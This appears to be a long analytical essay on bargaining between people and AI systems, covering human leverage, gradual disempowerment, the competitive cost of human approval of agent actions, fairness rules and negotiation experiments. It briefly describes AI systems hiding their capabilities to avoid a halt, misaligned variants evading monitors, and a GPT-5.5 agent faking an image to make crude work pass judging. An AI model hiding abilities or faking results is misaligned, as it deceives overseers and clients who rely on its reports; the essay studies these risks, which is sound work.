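People also bargain as separate parties. Suppose AI systems need chips that either of two countries can make. Each country had 100 before AI and would get 40 without a deal. If one asks for 70, the other can offer to supply the chips for 60, and they undercut each other until the price leaves the supplier with only 40. This happens however badly the AI systems need the chips. The systems' dependence on people protects them only if the suppliers act together or one group controls something the systems cannot get anywhere else.

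The benefit then goes to whoever controls the chokepoint. In another of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls the computing that AI depends on. Even if the AI system has no alignment, this elite stays better off than before AI until independence reaches 0.92. For everyone else to do the same when independence is only 0.5, the system needs an alignment of 0.81. Mohseni assumed that these people are weaker bargainers and have more to lose. If they had the elite's strengths, they would need no alignment at that level of independence. But the assumptions are plausible for people who can easily replace one another.

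### Why states and markets serve people

The usual reply is that institutions can hold a stronger party to its obligations. Courts protect people who could never win a fight, and states support citizens who cannot work. In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, Chakraborty (2026) argues that good relations between people and AI systems depend on institutions that preserve reciprocity between them.

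*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly, though less visibly, because institutions need people. Wages and other payments for work make up about 60% of the United States economy, and consumer spending is about 70% of it, so companies have to hire people and sell them things they want. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that needs skilled workers and a willing army has a reason to build schools and extend the vote, and even a dictator needs police officers who will obey orders.

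If AI systems do the work that institutions now need people for, institutions lose a reason to serve people, and people lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild version in which people stay rich but have little say over the economy's direction, and a severe one in which people cannot afford land and energy. Culture could change in a similar way. Harmful ideologies have tended to die out when they ruined the communities that held them, but an ideology that AI systems spread among themselves would not need healthy human followers.

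Their closest real example is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income and needs little tax from its citizens. Such states tend to be less accountable. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) goes further and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, whose governments share much of their oil money. The comparison is better evidence that people would lose political influence than that they would starve. However, the rulers of these countries still need human soldiers and officials, unlike the rulers of a fully automated state.

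Institutions can't easily make up for one another's failures. If people lose their wages, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on payments from a government that no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the state would have to be trustworthy enough to compensate for an economy that no longer depends on human work. States could similarly protect people from manipulative AI-made media, but only by gaining more control over what people see.

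On institutions, Mohseni answers that someone has to enforce the law. If AI systems remain obedient tools, the people who control them are the stronger party, and everyone else depends on how much those people care. If AI systems have aims of their own, a court protects people only while the consequences of breaking the law are serious enough to deter the systems. As the systems become more productive, the same fine or boycott deters them less. A law might still hold if a more powerful AI system enforced it or if developers had built respect for it into the systems, but both require alignment.

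This is a good objection to relying on institutions alone, but it does not show that alignment and institutions are interchangeable. Officials who care moderately about the public may behave much better when courts and voters can remove them. The same could be true of AI systems while penalties still affect them.

Both accounts also assume that AI keeps advancing while people's position weakens. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Mass unemployment could lead to political resistance well before AI systems became independent. Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to get harder as companies use their growing wealth to influence politics and as automated police replace officers who might side with protesters. The outcome probably depends on whether people lose their jobs before their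 political power.

### What to do while people still have leverage

Mohseni thinks leverage can give people time to find ways of verifying alignment, enforcing promises and giving AI systems goals that can be fully satisfied. His first recommendation is to measure how much the supply of labour, chips and electricity that AI systems need still depends on people, since test scores do not measure this. Kulveit and colleagues would also track AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make.

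Mohseni also wants people to keep the ability to harm the interests of AI systems after the systems stop needing people. This aim is hard to reconcile with Goldstein's proposal to give AI systems a physical territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that both sides have a border to respect. A border might help to limit a war, but a territory with its own power stations and factories would make the systems more independent and harder to threaten. Goldstein also suggests publishing a list of what people would destroy in response to each kind of attack, and building AI systems so differently from one another that they find it hard to act together. His other proposals are more trade and letting AI systems take part in democratic politics.

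Goldstein would cap the growth of AI capabilities and restrict the use of AI systems to improve AI. Mohseni warns against basing a decision to halt on capability alone, because every capable system would then have a reason to hide its abilities. A cap on something people can measure without a system's cooperation, such as the computing power used to train it, would partly avoid this problem. Goldstein also recommends better tests and more research into how AI systems reason, which would make it harder for them to hide their abilities.

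Promises and taxes are easier to secure early. Mohseni proposes that AI systems commit to future terms while people can still halt the transition. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* similarly argues for taxing AI before governments lose their reasons to look after citizens. Forethought proposes paying earlier, weaker systems to reveal any misalignment and help align their successors.

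Mohseni also recommends that monitors come from outside the population of AI systems they check, and that the expected penalty for a misaligned system be at least as large as what an aligned system gives to people. He sees control over chips and data centres as partly a question of who benefits, because the owners could use their leverage for themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and limiting what AI systems may own. They also propose developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests, and better tools for forecasting and collective bargaining. But they write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and they expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more people give up by following a limit, the stronger their incentive to get around it. A country that limited AI alone could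 also lose ground to less cautious ones, as in version 1c of the Production Web.

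## How much a competitor gains by dropping human interests

Most ways of protecting people put a competitor at some disadvantage. If the disadvantage is small, companies and countries could protect people with a modest agreement, and a party that broke it would gain little. If the disadvantage is large, every party will be tempted to break the agreement. Critch and Christiano both expect supporting people to take only a tiny share of resources in the long run, but they disagree about how much a competitor could gain in the early years by neglecting people.

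### Why the cost could be almost nothing

In the exchange with Critch, Christiano relied on Shulman's argument about colonising space. Shulman imagined two civilisations that start spreading through the universe at about the same time. One wants to fill it with happy people, and the other only wants to expand. The second seems bound to win because it diverts no resources to making people happy.

A civilisation that wants to create happy lives can finish expanding before it spends anything on them. Both it and a rival that only wants to expand would send out probes that build copies of themselves from whatever they find. Each probe must carry a huge store of information anyway, so an instruction to create good lives later might slow it by one part in a trillion. By the time the rival's probes had travelled 10 billion light years, the first civilisation's would be a hundredth of a light year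 behind. Even that gap would matter in an endless race, but this one has an end because the universe is expanding and most galaxies are already out of reach.

Hanson agreed with the reasoning but pointed out that it takes a lot of foresight and self-control to compete ruthlessly for so long and then stop. The argument also applies less well to people alive now, because they need food every year, whereas a civilisation can postpone creating happy lives.

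In reply, Critch accepted that a competitor gains very little in the long run by dropping human interests, but thought that short-sighted groups interested only in power could quickly outcompete the rest while several groups were racing to build powerful AI. For example, a company that plans to be generous in fifty years can't do so if a competitor takes it over within five years.

### Spending on people and waiting for people

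Suppose a company reinvests everything and doubles in size each year. A competitor that starts at the same size spends 1% of what it could reinvest on people instead, so it grows by 99% a year. After fifty years, the first company is (2 ÷ 1.99)⁵⁰, or about 1.3, times as large as the competitor. Another competitor, also the same size at the start, spends nothing on people but has them approve its decisions, which slows its growth to 50% a year. After ten years, the first company is (2 ÷ 1.5)¹⁰, or about 18, times as large as this competitor.

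| What the competitor does | Yearly growth | How many times larger the first company is after 10 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends 1% of reinvestment on people | 99% | 1.05 | 1.3 |
| Spends 10% of reinvestment on people | 90% | 1.7 | 13 |
| Waits for people's approval | 50% | 18 | 1.8 million |

The competitor that waits would still be 58 times its original size after ten years, and its owners would be rich. They would be in trouble only if the larger company used its size against them, for instance by outbidding them for land and energy.

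The difference also affects how tempting it is to cheat. If both companies had agreed to wait for approval and one secretly stopped waiting for a year, it would end the year a third larger than the other. If they had agreed to spend 1% on people, a company that cheated for a year would gain only half a percent.

The 50% growth rate is invented, though, and it assumes very slow approval. A company growing at that rate takes about twenty and a half months to double instead of twelve, so human approval would add more than eight months to each doubling. If a board instead stopped the company for one week in each doubling, the first company would be only 14% larger than the second after ten years.

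Waiting for human approval puts a company at a greater disadvantage as machines get faster. Suppose a company doubles in size after every 50 consecutive decisions, and each decision takes a week of machine work followed by a day for a person to approve it. A competitor that starts at the same size but skips the approvals is about 9% larger after a year. If machines do each week's work in a day but people still need a day to approve it, the competitor doubles every 50 days while the company doubles every 100. After a year, the competitor is more than 12 times as large.

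People could avoid most of this loss by approving one plan for all 50 decisions. If approval took a day, the competitor would be only about 10% larger after a year. Construction and shipping also take time no matter who approves them, so few companies could double every 50 days.

Shulman's argument is about spending, while Critch's story of the board that gives up its check-ins is about waiting, so both could be right. The misaligned variants in Mohseni's model also gain by not spending, and they spread when monitors take less from them than aligned variants give to people.

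### Whether people still approve what AI agents do

Some of the most detailed evidence on waiting for human approval comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. When Anthropic collected the data for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it for about 750 sessions.

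Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in. But people who dislike handing over control may stop using the product early, so the figures don't prove that individual users became more trusting.

Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents its customers had built. It estimated that 73% of the actions involved a person in some way and that only 0.8% were irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. These estimates are rough, because an AI model classified the actions and could not detect whether somebody checked the work later. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, so they are weak evidence of how a bank or a hospital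 uses AI.

In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default on its individual and team plans, replacing user approval of each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that users were approving 97% of requests, many of them probably by reflex. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, but approving each action was probably still giving users very little protection.

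Dropping approvals may have made users faster. Anthropic found that business customers who used the automated check submitted about 25% more code changes. But it did not describe a controlled comparison, and people who already produced more may have been more eager to switch. Even if the check caused the whole difference, its importance depends on whether the gain compounds. A single gain of 25% would leave a competitor that keeps approvals behind by a factor of 1.25. If that competitor grew by 80% a year while others grew by 100%, it would be behind by a factor of about 2.9 after ten years.

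The reason for dropping approval is close to the one in Critch's story. Vorwerck (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*, says human oversight "becomes the bottleneck" when agents work for hours or many work at once. Anthropic says Nuro, a company that uses the automated check, has agents do research overnight and return finished code for people to review in the morning.

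But approving commands is very different from a board checking that a company still serves its owners. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. They gave up approving single actions, which was slow and rarely changed anything, and kept approving plans, which often changed what the agent did. This is partly reassuring, since approving plans takes much less time than approving every step. It also doesn't look like a bargaining failure, because the users who switched apparently preferred to work this way whatever their competitors did. Critch's prediction is about what happens later, when reviewing the plans also takes too long.

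### How much work AI can take over

A company gains little by dropping people whose work its machines cannot do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measured how much paid freelance work AI agents could complete. Its 240 projects, such as product designs, animations and architectural plans, came mostly from freelancers on Upwork. They had taken professionals 28.9 hours on average, and half had cost $200 or less. Each agent received the client's instructions and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

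The figure has risen quickly. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. Some of the improvement came from a setup in which a second agent criticised the work and the first revised it. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

An agent that can do 41% of these projects may not be able to replace 41% of freelancers. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that require dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Regular jobs also involve more than separate projects. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects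 of its employees.

Companies could also overestimate what they gain by dropping people. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges about older models. The automated judge then accepted 17.9% of the projects by a newer model, GPT-5.5, while human judges accepted only 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and the 3D model itself was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge had to open the 3D model in design software, which AI systems still did badly. An automated check may therefore be better than a tired person at spotting a dangerous command but much worse at judging finished work, and a company that used it for both would look more productive than it was.

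### What has happened to jobs

Evidence from the job market is mixed. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang, who study business at the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), they found that demand fell by about 7% in the fields most exposed to language models. In those fields, a freelancer's education, experience and ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who would be hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. If clients increasingly choose by price, skilled freelancers have less leverage even when they find work.

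*Work at the Frontier*, a study by OpenAI and Upwork, is more encouraging. It describes larger budgets and more hours for freelance projects that involve AI. Both findings could be true, because clients may spend less on work that AI can do and more on people who know how to use it.

Studies of young workers also disagree. In August 2026 the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen estimated that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but it found no clear fall in the total number employed. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also dropped in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something other than AI was at least partly responsible.

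These findings fit the early stages of Critch's Production Web story, but they also fit an ordinary change in technology that eliminates some people's jobs and creates work for others. None of them resembles the wholesale replacement in that story.

### Why people could become both cheap to keep and unnecessary

The growth model in *We Won't Be Missed*, a 2025 paper by the economist Pascual Restrepo, assumes that computing power can do all economically valuable work. In the model, wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker. If $5 of computing can do an hour of an accountant's work, no employer gains by paying an accountant more than $5 an hour. As computing power grows, workers' share of income falls towards zero.

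Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh found a wider range of outcomes in their 2024 paper *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. Wages in their model depend on how fast automation advances relative to the accumulation of capital. If there are always enough complex tasks left for people, wages can rise forever. If machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse, and they may start to fall earlier if automation moves faster than investment.

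The pessimistic outcome partly supports Shulman. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays 60 of them in wages. AI then takes over all the work, and output grows to 6,000 units. Giving people their old income would take only 1% of output, if food, land and energy cost no more than before. But if wages disappeared when output had only reached 200 units, the same income would take 30%. Providing for people could therefore take a large share of output at first and a small share later, which supports Critch's concern about the early years even without any delay for approval.

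Even if supporting people costs little, no one might choose to pay for it. In Restrepo's model, an economy rich enough to support everyone for 1% of output would also lose little output if people stopped working, so a strike would give them very little leverage.

### How researchers could measure the cost of waiting

Randomised experiments could show how much human approval slows companies down. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, offers a possible design. METR randomly assigned people to work with one of two AI models and gave each person eight working hours to make the same program run faster. People using the newer model took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

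Researchers could give every team the same model and vary how much of its work each team must approve. Some teams would approve every action, others would approve only plans, and others would see only the finished work. Each team would need to do a series of projects that built on one another, because researchers cannot tell from a single task whether delays compound. Human experts would judge the results, so that fast but faulty work did not count as a gain.

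Researchers would learn the most from this experiment by repeating it with each new generation of models. If teams that approved plans stayed about 10% behind, Christiano and Shulman would have good reason to think that companies could keep people involved and still compete. If those teams fell further behind each time, waiting for approval would be as serious a disadvantage as Critch fears, at least in software. The same approvals might make almost no difference in industries such as construction, where the physical work takes months.

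## Whether the parties can agree on what is fair

Even if companies knew exactly what human approval cost them, they would still have to agree on how much each should give up. Suppose two AI developers want to halve the total number of chips they use for training, to give safety researchers more time. One has 300,000 chips and the other has 100,000. If each gives up half of its chips, they keep 150,000 and 50,000. If they accept the same ceiling, they keep 100,000 each. If they give up equal numbers, the larger developer keeps 200,000 and the smaller one keeps none.

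Each of these plans treats the developers equally in some way. If the larger developer insists on keeping 150,000 chips and the smaller one on keeping 100,000, their demands exceed the limit by 50,000. They may fail to agree, even if each would have preferred the other's plan to carrying on as before.

### Two reasonable rules

The Nash solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains, is one of several rules that economists consider reasonable. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed another, which gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could have hoped for.

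Suppose two parties can share 100 hours on a powerful computer. The second party has only enough work for 50 hours, and neither gets any time without a deal. The Nash solution is the split that gives the largest product when the two parties' hours are multiplied. That is 50 hours each, since 50 × 50 = 2,500, while 60 × 40, for example, is 2,400. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get, which is 100 hours for the first party and 50 for the second. If that fraction is f, then 100f + 50f = 100, so f is two thirds. The first party gets about 67 hours and the second about 33.

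Both parties have a good argument. The second can point out that if it had enough work for all 100 hours, both rules would recommend an equal split. Its limit rules out only splits that give it more than 50 hours, which nobody is proposing, so the limit shouldn't matter. Economists call this principle independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar, 2026) lists it as one of four conditions that together lead to the Nash solution. The others are that the parties waste nothing, that parties in identical positions get the same payoff, and that the result doesn't depend on the units in which each party measures its payoff.

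The first party can reply that the equal split gives the second everything it could use, while the first gets only half. If the first demands 67 hours and the second demands 50, their demands total 117 hours, and both may get nothing.

Adding a possible deal can also leave one party worse off under the Nash solution, in some cases where the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would benefit both. Suppose two parties can choose a deal worth 75 to each of them, or a deal worth 100 to either one and nothing to the other. They can also toss a weighted coin to choose between deals. Both rules give each party 75. A new technology then makes possible a deal worth 100 to the first party and 70 to the second. The Nash solution selects the new deal, because 100 × 70 is more than 75 × 75, and the second party loses 5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would give both parties about 77. A party that expected to bargain under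 the Nash solution might therefore try to block a useful invention.

Other rules equalise the parties' gains or maximise their total. To apply them, someone has to compare one party's payoff with another's, which neither the Nash solution nor the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule requires. This comparison is hard between two people and would be harder between a person and Salib and Goldstein's AI system that only wants to discover prime numbers, because nobody knows how to compare the value of a prime to that system with the value of a meal to a person.

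### AI systems that learn different rules

Developers could build such a disagreement into AI systems without noticing. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies systems that different principals train separately and that interact only after training. In one of its games, two players get nothing unless they choose the same option, B or S. If both choose B, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. They could also agree to let a coin decide.

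| Agreement | First player | Second player | Total | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose B | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose S | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| A fair coin decides | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Each agreement is best by a different reasonable standard. The first has the highest total payoff, the second gives the worse-off player the most, and the coin flip has the highest product of average payoffs, so it is the Nash solution. Stastny and colleagues call a clash between such standards normative disagreement.

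Disagreement about what is fair doesn't arise in every game. If one option gave the two players payoffs of 3 and 2, and the other gave them 2 and 3, any impartial standard would recommend tossing a fair coin. Impartiality can also rule out some selfish demands. If one option gave them 15 and 10, and the other gave them 1 and 11, the second player would prefer the latter, but no impartial standard would support it.

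Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of simple AI systems, then had systems from different pairs play each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the two companies' choice about human review, the systems usually cooperated with strangers. In games like the one in the table, they did slightly worse with strangers that followed the same standard than with their own partners, and much worse with strangers that followed a different one. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, some systems punished behavior that followed a different standard of fairness as if it were cheating.

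The researchers then gave some systems a list of acceptable standards instead of a single one. When such a system detected that its partner was following another standard on the list, it could switch to that standard instead of punishing its partner. Cooperation failed only when the two systems' lists had no standard in common.

But a flexible system is easy to exploit. If the first player will accept either the highest total or equal payoffs, and the second will accept only equal payoffs, each gets 2. The first player gets half what it would have got if the second had been the flexible one. Each principal therefore has a reason to send a stubborn system and hope the other sends a flexible one. If both send stubborn systems, they get nothing.

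These systems were far simpler than current language models, which can discuss what is fair before they act. Discussion should help with misunderstandings, such as mistaking a different standard of fairness for cheating. It would do less to reduce the advantage of being stubborn, since a system can discuss fairness and still refuse to compromise.

Developers could avoid the problem by giving all their systems the same rule. Singh and colleagues built a system that proposes agreements close to the Nash solution. By their measure of closeness, it scored 99% on artificial problems but 54% and 89% on two collections of negotiations between people. The system never proposed less than a party could get without a deal. But a developer whose customers would do better under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule might not want to use this system. Developers could probably agree on a rule most easily before they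 know which one would favour their customers.

### Making a dispute less costly without settling it

Parties that can't agree on a fair outcome may still be able to make their dispute less destructive. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses the game of Chicken to explain how. In this game, two drivers race towards each other and each can dare or swerve. The first number in each cell is the first driver's payoff.

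| | Second driver dares | Second driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| First driver dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| First driver swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Each driver may expect to dare while the other swerves, and so expect a payoff of 5. In this version of the game, the drivers can get at most 8 between them, which they reach if the second driver concedes completely, leaving the first with 8 and the second with nothing. No deal can therefore give both drivers the 5 they expect. A driver who secretly plans to swerve also has a reason to deny it, to get better terms.

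A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the game that leaves nobody worse off, however the game turns out. The drivers could agree in advance to play this game instead:

| | Second driver dares | Second driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| First driver dares | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| First driver swerves | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old payoff plus 2.5. The new game is milder, but the drivers should play it the same way. In both games, daring is the better choice for a driver who thinks there is less than a one in six chance that the other will dare. Whatever choices a driver expects in the original game, they should expect the same ones in the new game, with payoffs at least as good.

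To create the new game, the drivers agree what they will do in each case, and then each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper. If both write "dare", they draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance that they really crash and a 7 in 12 chance that both swerve. If only the first driver writes "dare", the second gives way and the first pays the second 3. Two AI systems that negotiate for rival companies could settle a dispute in a similar way, by agreeing to a small chance of carrying out a damaging threat rather than a certainty.

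The same idea could help someone who writes rules for other people's disputes. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) describes a person who must decide whether Alice and Bob will play Chicken or receive $5 each. The better choice depends on how Alice and Bob would play, which the person may not know. Replacing Chicken with a safe improvement doesn't require that knowledge. For computer programs, *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes a form of renegotiation in which each program works out what would happen by default and, if the result would be wasteful, both switch to one that is better for both.

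Whether such an improvement exists depends on what the parties can promise. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on randomly generated games and found that improvements were much more common, and larger, when the players could promise each other payments. If the players can also sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the result, an improvement exists in nearly every game in which the players' total payoff can vary.

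None of this makes the outcome fair, since a driver who swerves while the other dares still gets 3 while the other gets 5. The drivers can also disagree about which safe improvement to adopt. Adding 2 to each of the first driver's original payoffs and leaving the second driver's unchanged would also be safe, but only the first driver would benefit. Still, they would be disagreeing about how to share a gain, and either could refuse without ending up worse off than before. A more serious worry is that making clashes less harmful might lead parties to start disputes they would otherwise have avoided.

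### An AI system with two owners

Two principals could also avoid a clash between their AI systems by sharing one system. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* suggests that agreements to build a joint system may be especially worth encouraging. Critch worked on such systems several years before he wrote about the Production Web. He hoped countries that could agree on how to share a powerful AI system would be less likely to race to build rival ones.

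Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proved that if the principals have different beliefs about what will happen, it can be wasteful to decide at the start how much weight the system will give each of them and never change it. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the result with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Nobody has seen the cake yet. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that it is red and a 10% chance that it is green, and Bob believes the opposite.

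If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives Alice the whole cake if the cake is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but both prefer the second plan because it is in effect a bet that each expects to win.

A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this plan. If it gives Alice and Bob equal weight, it always cuts the cake in half, because two halves are worth 40 in total and giving one person the whole cake is worth 30. If it gives one of them more than two thirds of the weight, that person gets the whole cake whatever its colour.

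Critch's theorem describes what an efficient system must do instead. At each step, it has to choose the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂.

Here w₁ and w₂ are the principals' initial weights. P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of the system's observations so far under each principal's beliefs. E₁ and E₂ measure how well the action would serve each principal, according to that principal's own beliefs. The system therefore shifts weight towards whichever principal predicted events better.

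Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake turns out to be red. Alice's weight becomes proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and Bob's to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Alice gets the whole cake, because that now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while cutting it in half scores 20 and giving it all to Bob scores 3.

Small differences in prediction can greatly change the parties' weights over time. Suppose a company and a government share an AI system with equal initial weights. The company thinks that each of a long series of experiments has a 60% chance of success, while the government thinks the chance is 40%. After 100 experiments, 60 have succeeded. The company's weight is then (0.6 ÷ 0.4)²⁰, or more than 3,000, times the government's, and the system gives almost no weight to what the government wants. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute,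 where Critch also worked, has noted that his method gives a large advantage to whoever is better at predicting what the system will observe. An AI company would often have this advantage over a government, and a principal that was itself a more capable AI system would have an even larger advantage over both.

The theorem assumes that each principal knows what the other believes and still disagrees. But a government that knew the company had better information should change its forecasts instead of betting against the company. Critch suggests that one principal might give up some influence in return for what the other knows.

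A deal that looked fair when the principals signed it may look very unfair later. Bob agreed to the plan because he expected 27, but he ends up with nothing, and he may want to take the robot back. Critch and Russell write that building such bets into contracts could make negotiations more successful if the principals are still willing to uphold the contract once the bets are settled. A country that has lost its say over a military AI system may be less forgiving than someone who has lost a cake. The principals could guarantee each other a minimum share, but this would lower their expected payoffs. If the robot must always give each person at least half the cake, for instance, they each expect 20 instead of 27.

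Different beliefs can therefore either help or hurt a bargain. In Fearon's example, two states that are each sure of winning a war can't find a settlement that suits them both. Alice and Bob are also confident, but this makes a deal more attractive because they can check the cake's colour without fighting.

The theorem also doesn't determine the initial weights. Critch points out that a system that served only one principal would be efficient, though the other would never agree to it. Each principal will accept only weights that leave it at least as well off as it would be without the shared system, so it has a reason to exaggerate how well it would do alone.

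### How people and AI systems bargain in experiments

Real bargainers rarely know each other's payoffs well enough to calculate a Nash solution. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared how 216 people, two language models and specially written programs bargained with only partial information. In each game, three players traded coloured chips. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, but the other colours were worth between $0.10 and $1.00 to each player, and only that player knew the values. The players took turns proposing trades, nine in all. People played only with people, and each kind of AI system only with its own kind.

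The specially written programs estimated the other players' values from the trades those players accepted or refused, and achieved 74% to 80% of the largest possible total gain. People and the language model GPT-4o achieved 54% to 69%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42% to 45%.

People and GPT-4o did about equally well but bargained differently. People tended to offer one chip for one chip. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes at a loss, and other language models usually accepted. The specially written programs asked for more than they offered, and the other players often refused.

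Trading one chip for one chip can divide the gains very unequally, even though it sounds fair. Suppose two players both value green chips at $0.50, but one values blue chips at $0.45 and the other values them at $1.00. If the first gives the second a blue chip for a green one, the first gains $0.05 and the second gains $0.50. People may have used this rule because they could count chips but could not see each other's values. When values are private, no bargaining procedure can guarantee both that every worthwhile trade happens and that each side does best by being honest about its values. A rule that is easy to check may be the best that people can do, even if it is only roughly fair.

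GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and newer models may be less generous. The experiment also provides little evidence of how generous models would do against aggressive ones, because the different kinds of player never played each other.

Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had people bargain with an AI system. They recruited 78 participants at the University of Osaka and had them divide 100 points in each of ten rounds. One player made an offer, the other could refuse and make a counteroffer, and the first could then make a final offer. Each refusal multiplied the first player's points from any later agreement by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4, so delay hurt the second player more. If the second player refused the final offer, both got nothing.

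If both players cared only about their own points, the first player would offer 16. The first player could demand all 100 points in the final round, which would be worth 36 to the first player after two refusals. To get the first player to settle in the second round, the second player would have to offer 60 points, which are also worth 36 to the first player after one refusal. That would leave 40 points, worth only 16 to the second player, so an immediate offer of 16 is just as good.

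Almost nobody offered so little. A third of the participants bargained with each other, and their opening offers averaged 41.7 points. Another third bargained with GPT-5.4 and offered it an average of 38.2. The rest also bargained with GPT-5.4, but its points might determine another participant's payment. They offered it an average of 38.3.

Participants accepted opening offers below 50 points about equally often whether they came from people (85.3%) or from GPT-5.4 (86.0%), but they accepted 97.6% when GPT-5.4's points could benefit a person. Participants seem to have been slightly less generous to a machine, and less willing to punish it when a person might suffer too. A company whose AI system bargains with customers might get better terms by reminding them that somebody's pay depends on the result. But each group had only 26 participants, mostly students, so the size of these effects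 is uncertain.

### When one side has a better negotiator

Fairness also depends on who does the negotiating. In December 2025, Anthropic set up a market in which AI systems bought and sold the belongings of 69 of its employees. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), each employee had $100 to spend and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. The AI systems then negotiated without further help. In the version of the market whose deals were honored, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to exchange the goods.

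Anthropic ran three other versions at the same time to gather data. In two of them, it randomly gave each employee either Claude Opus 4.5, its most capable model at the time, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference was about an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. One seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did.

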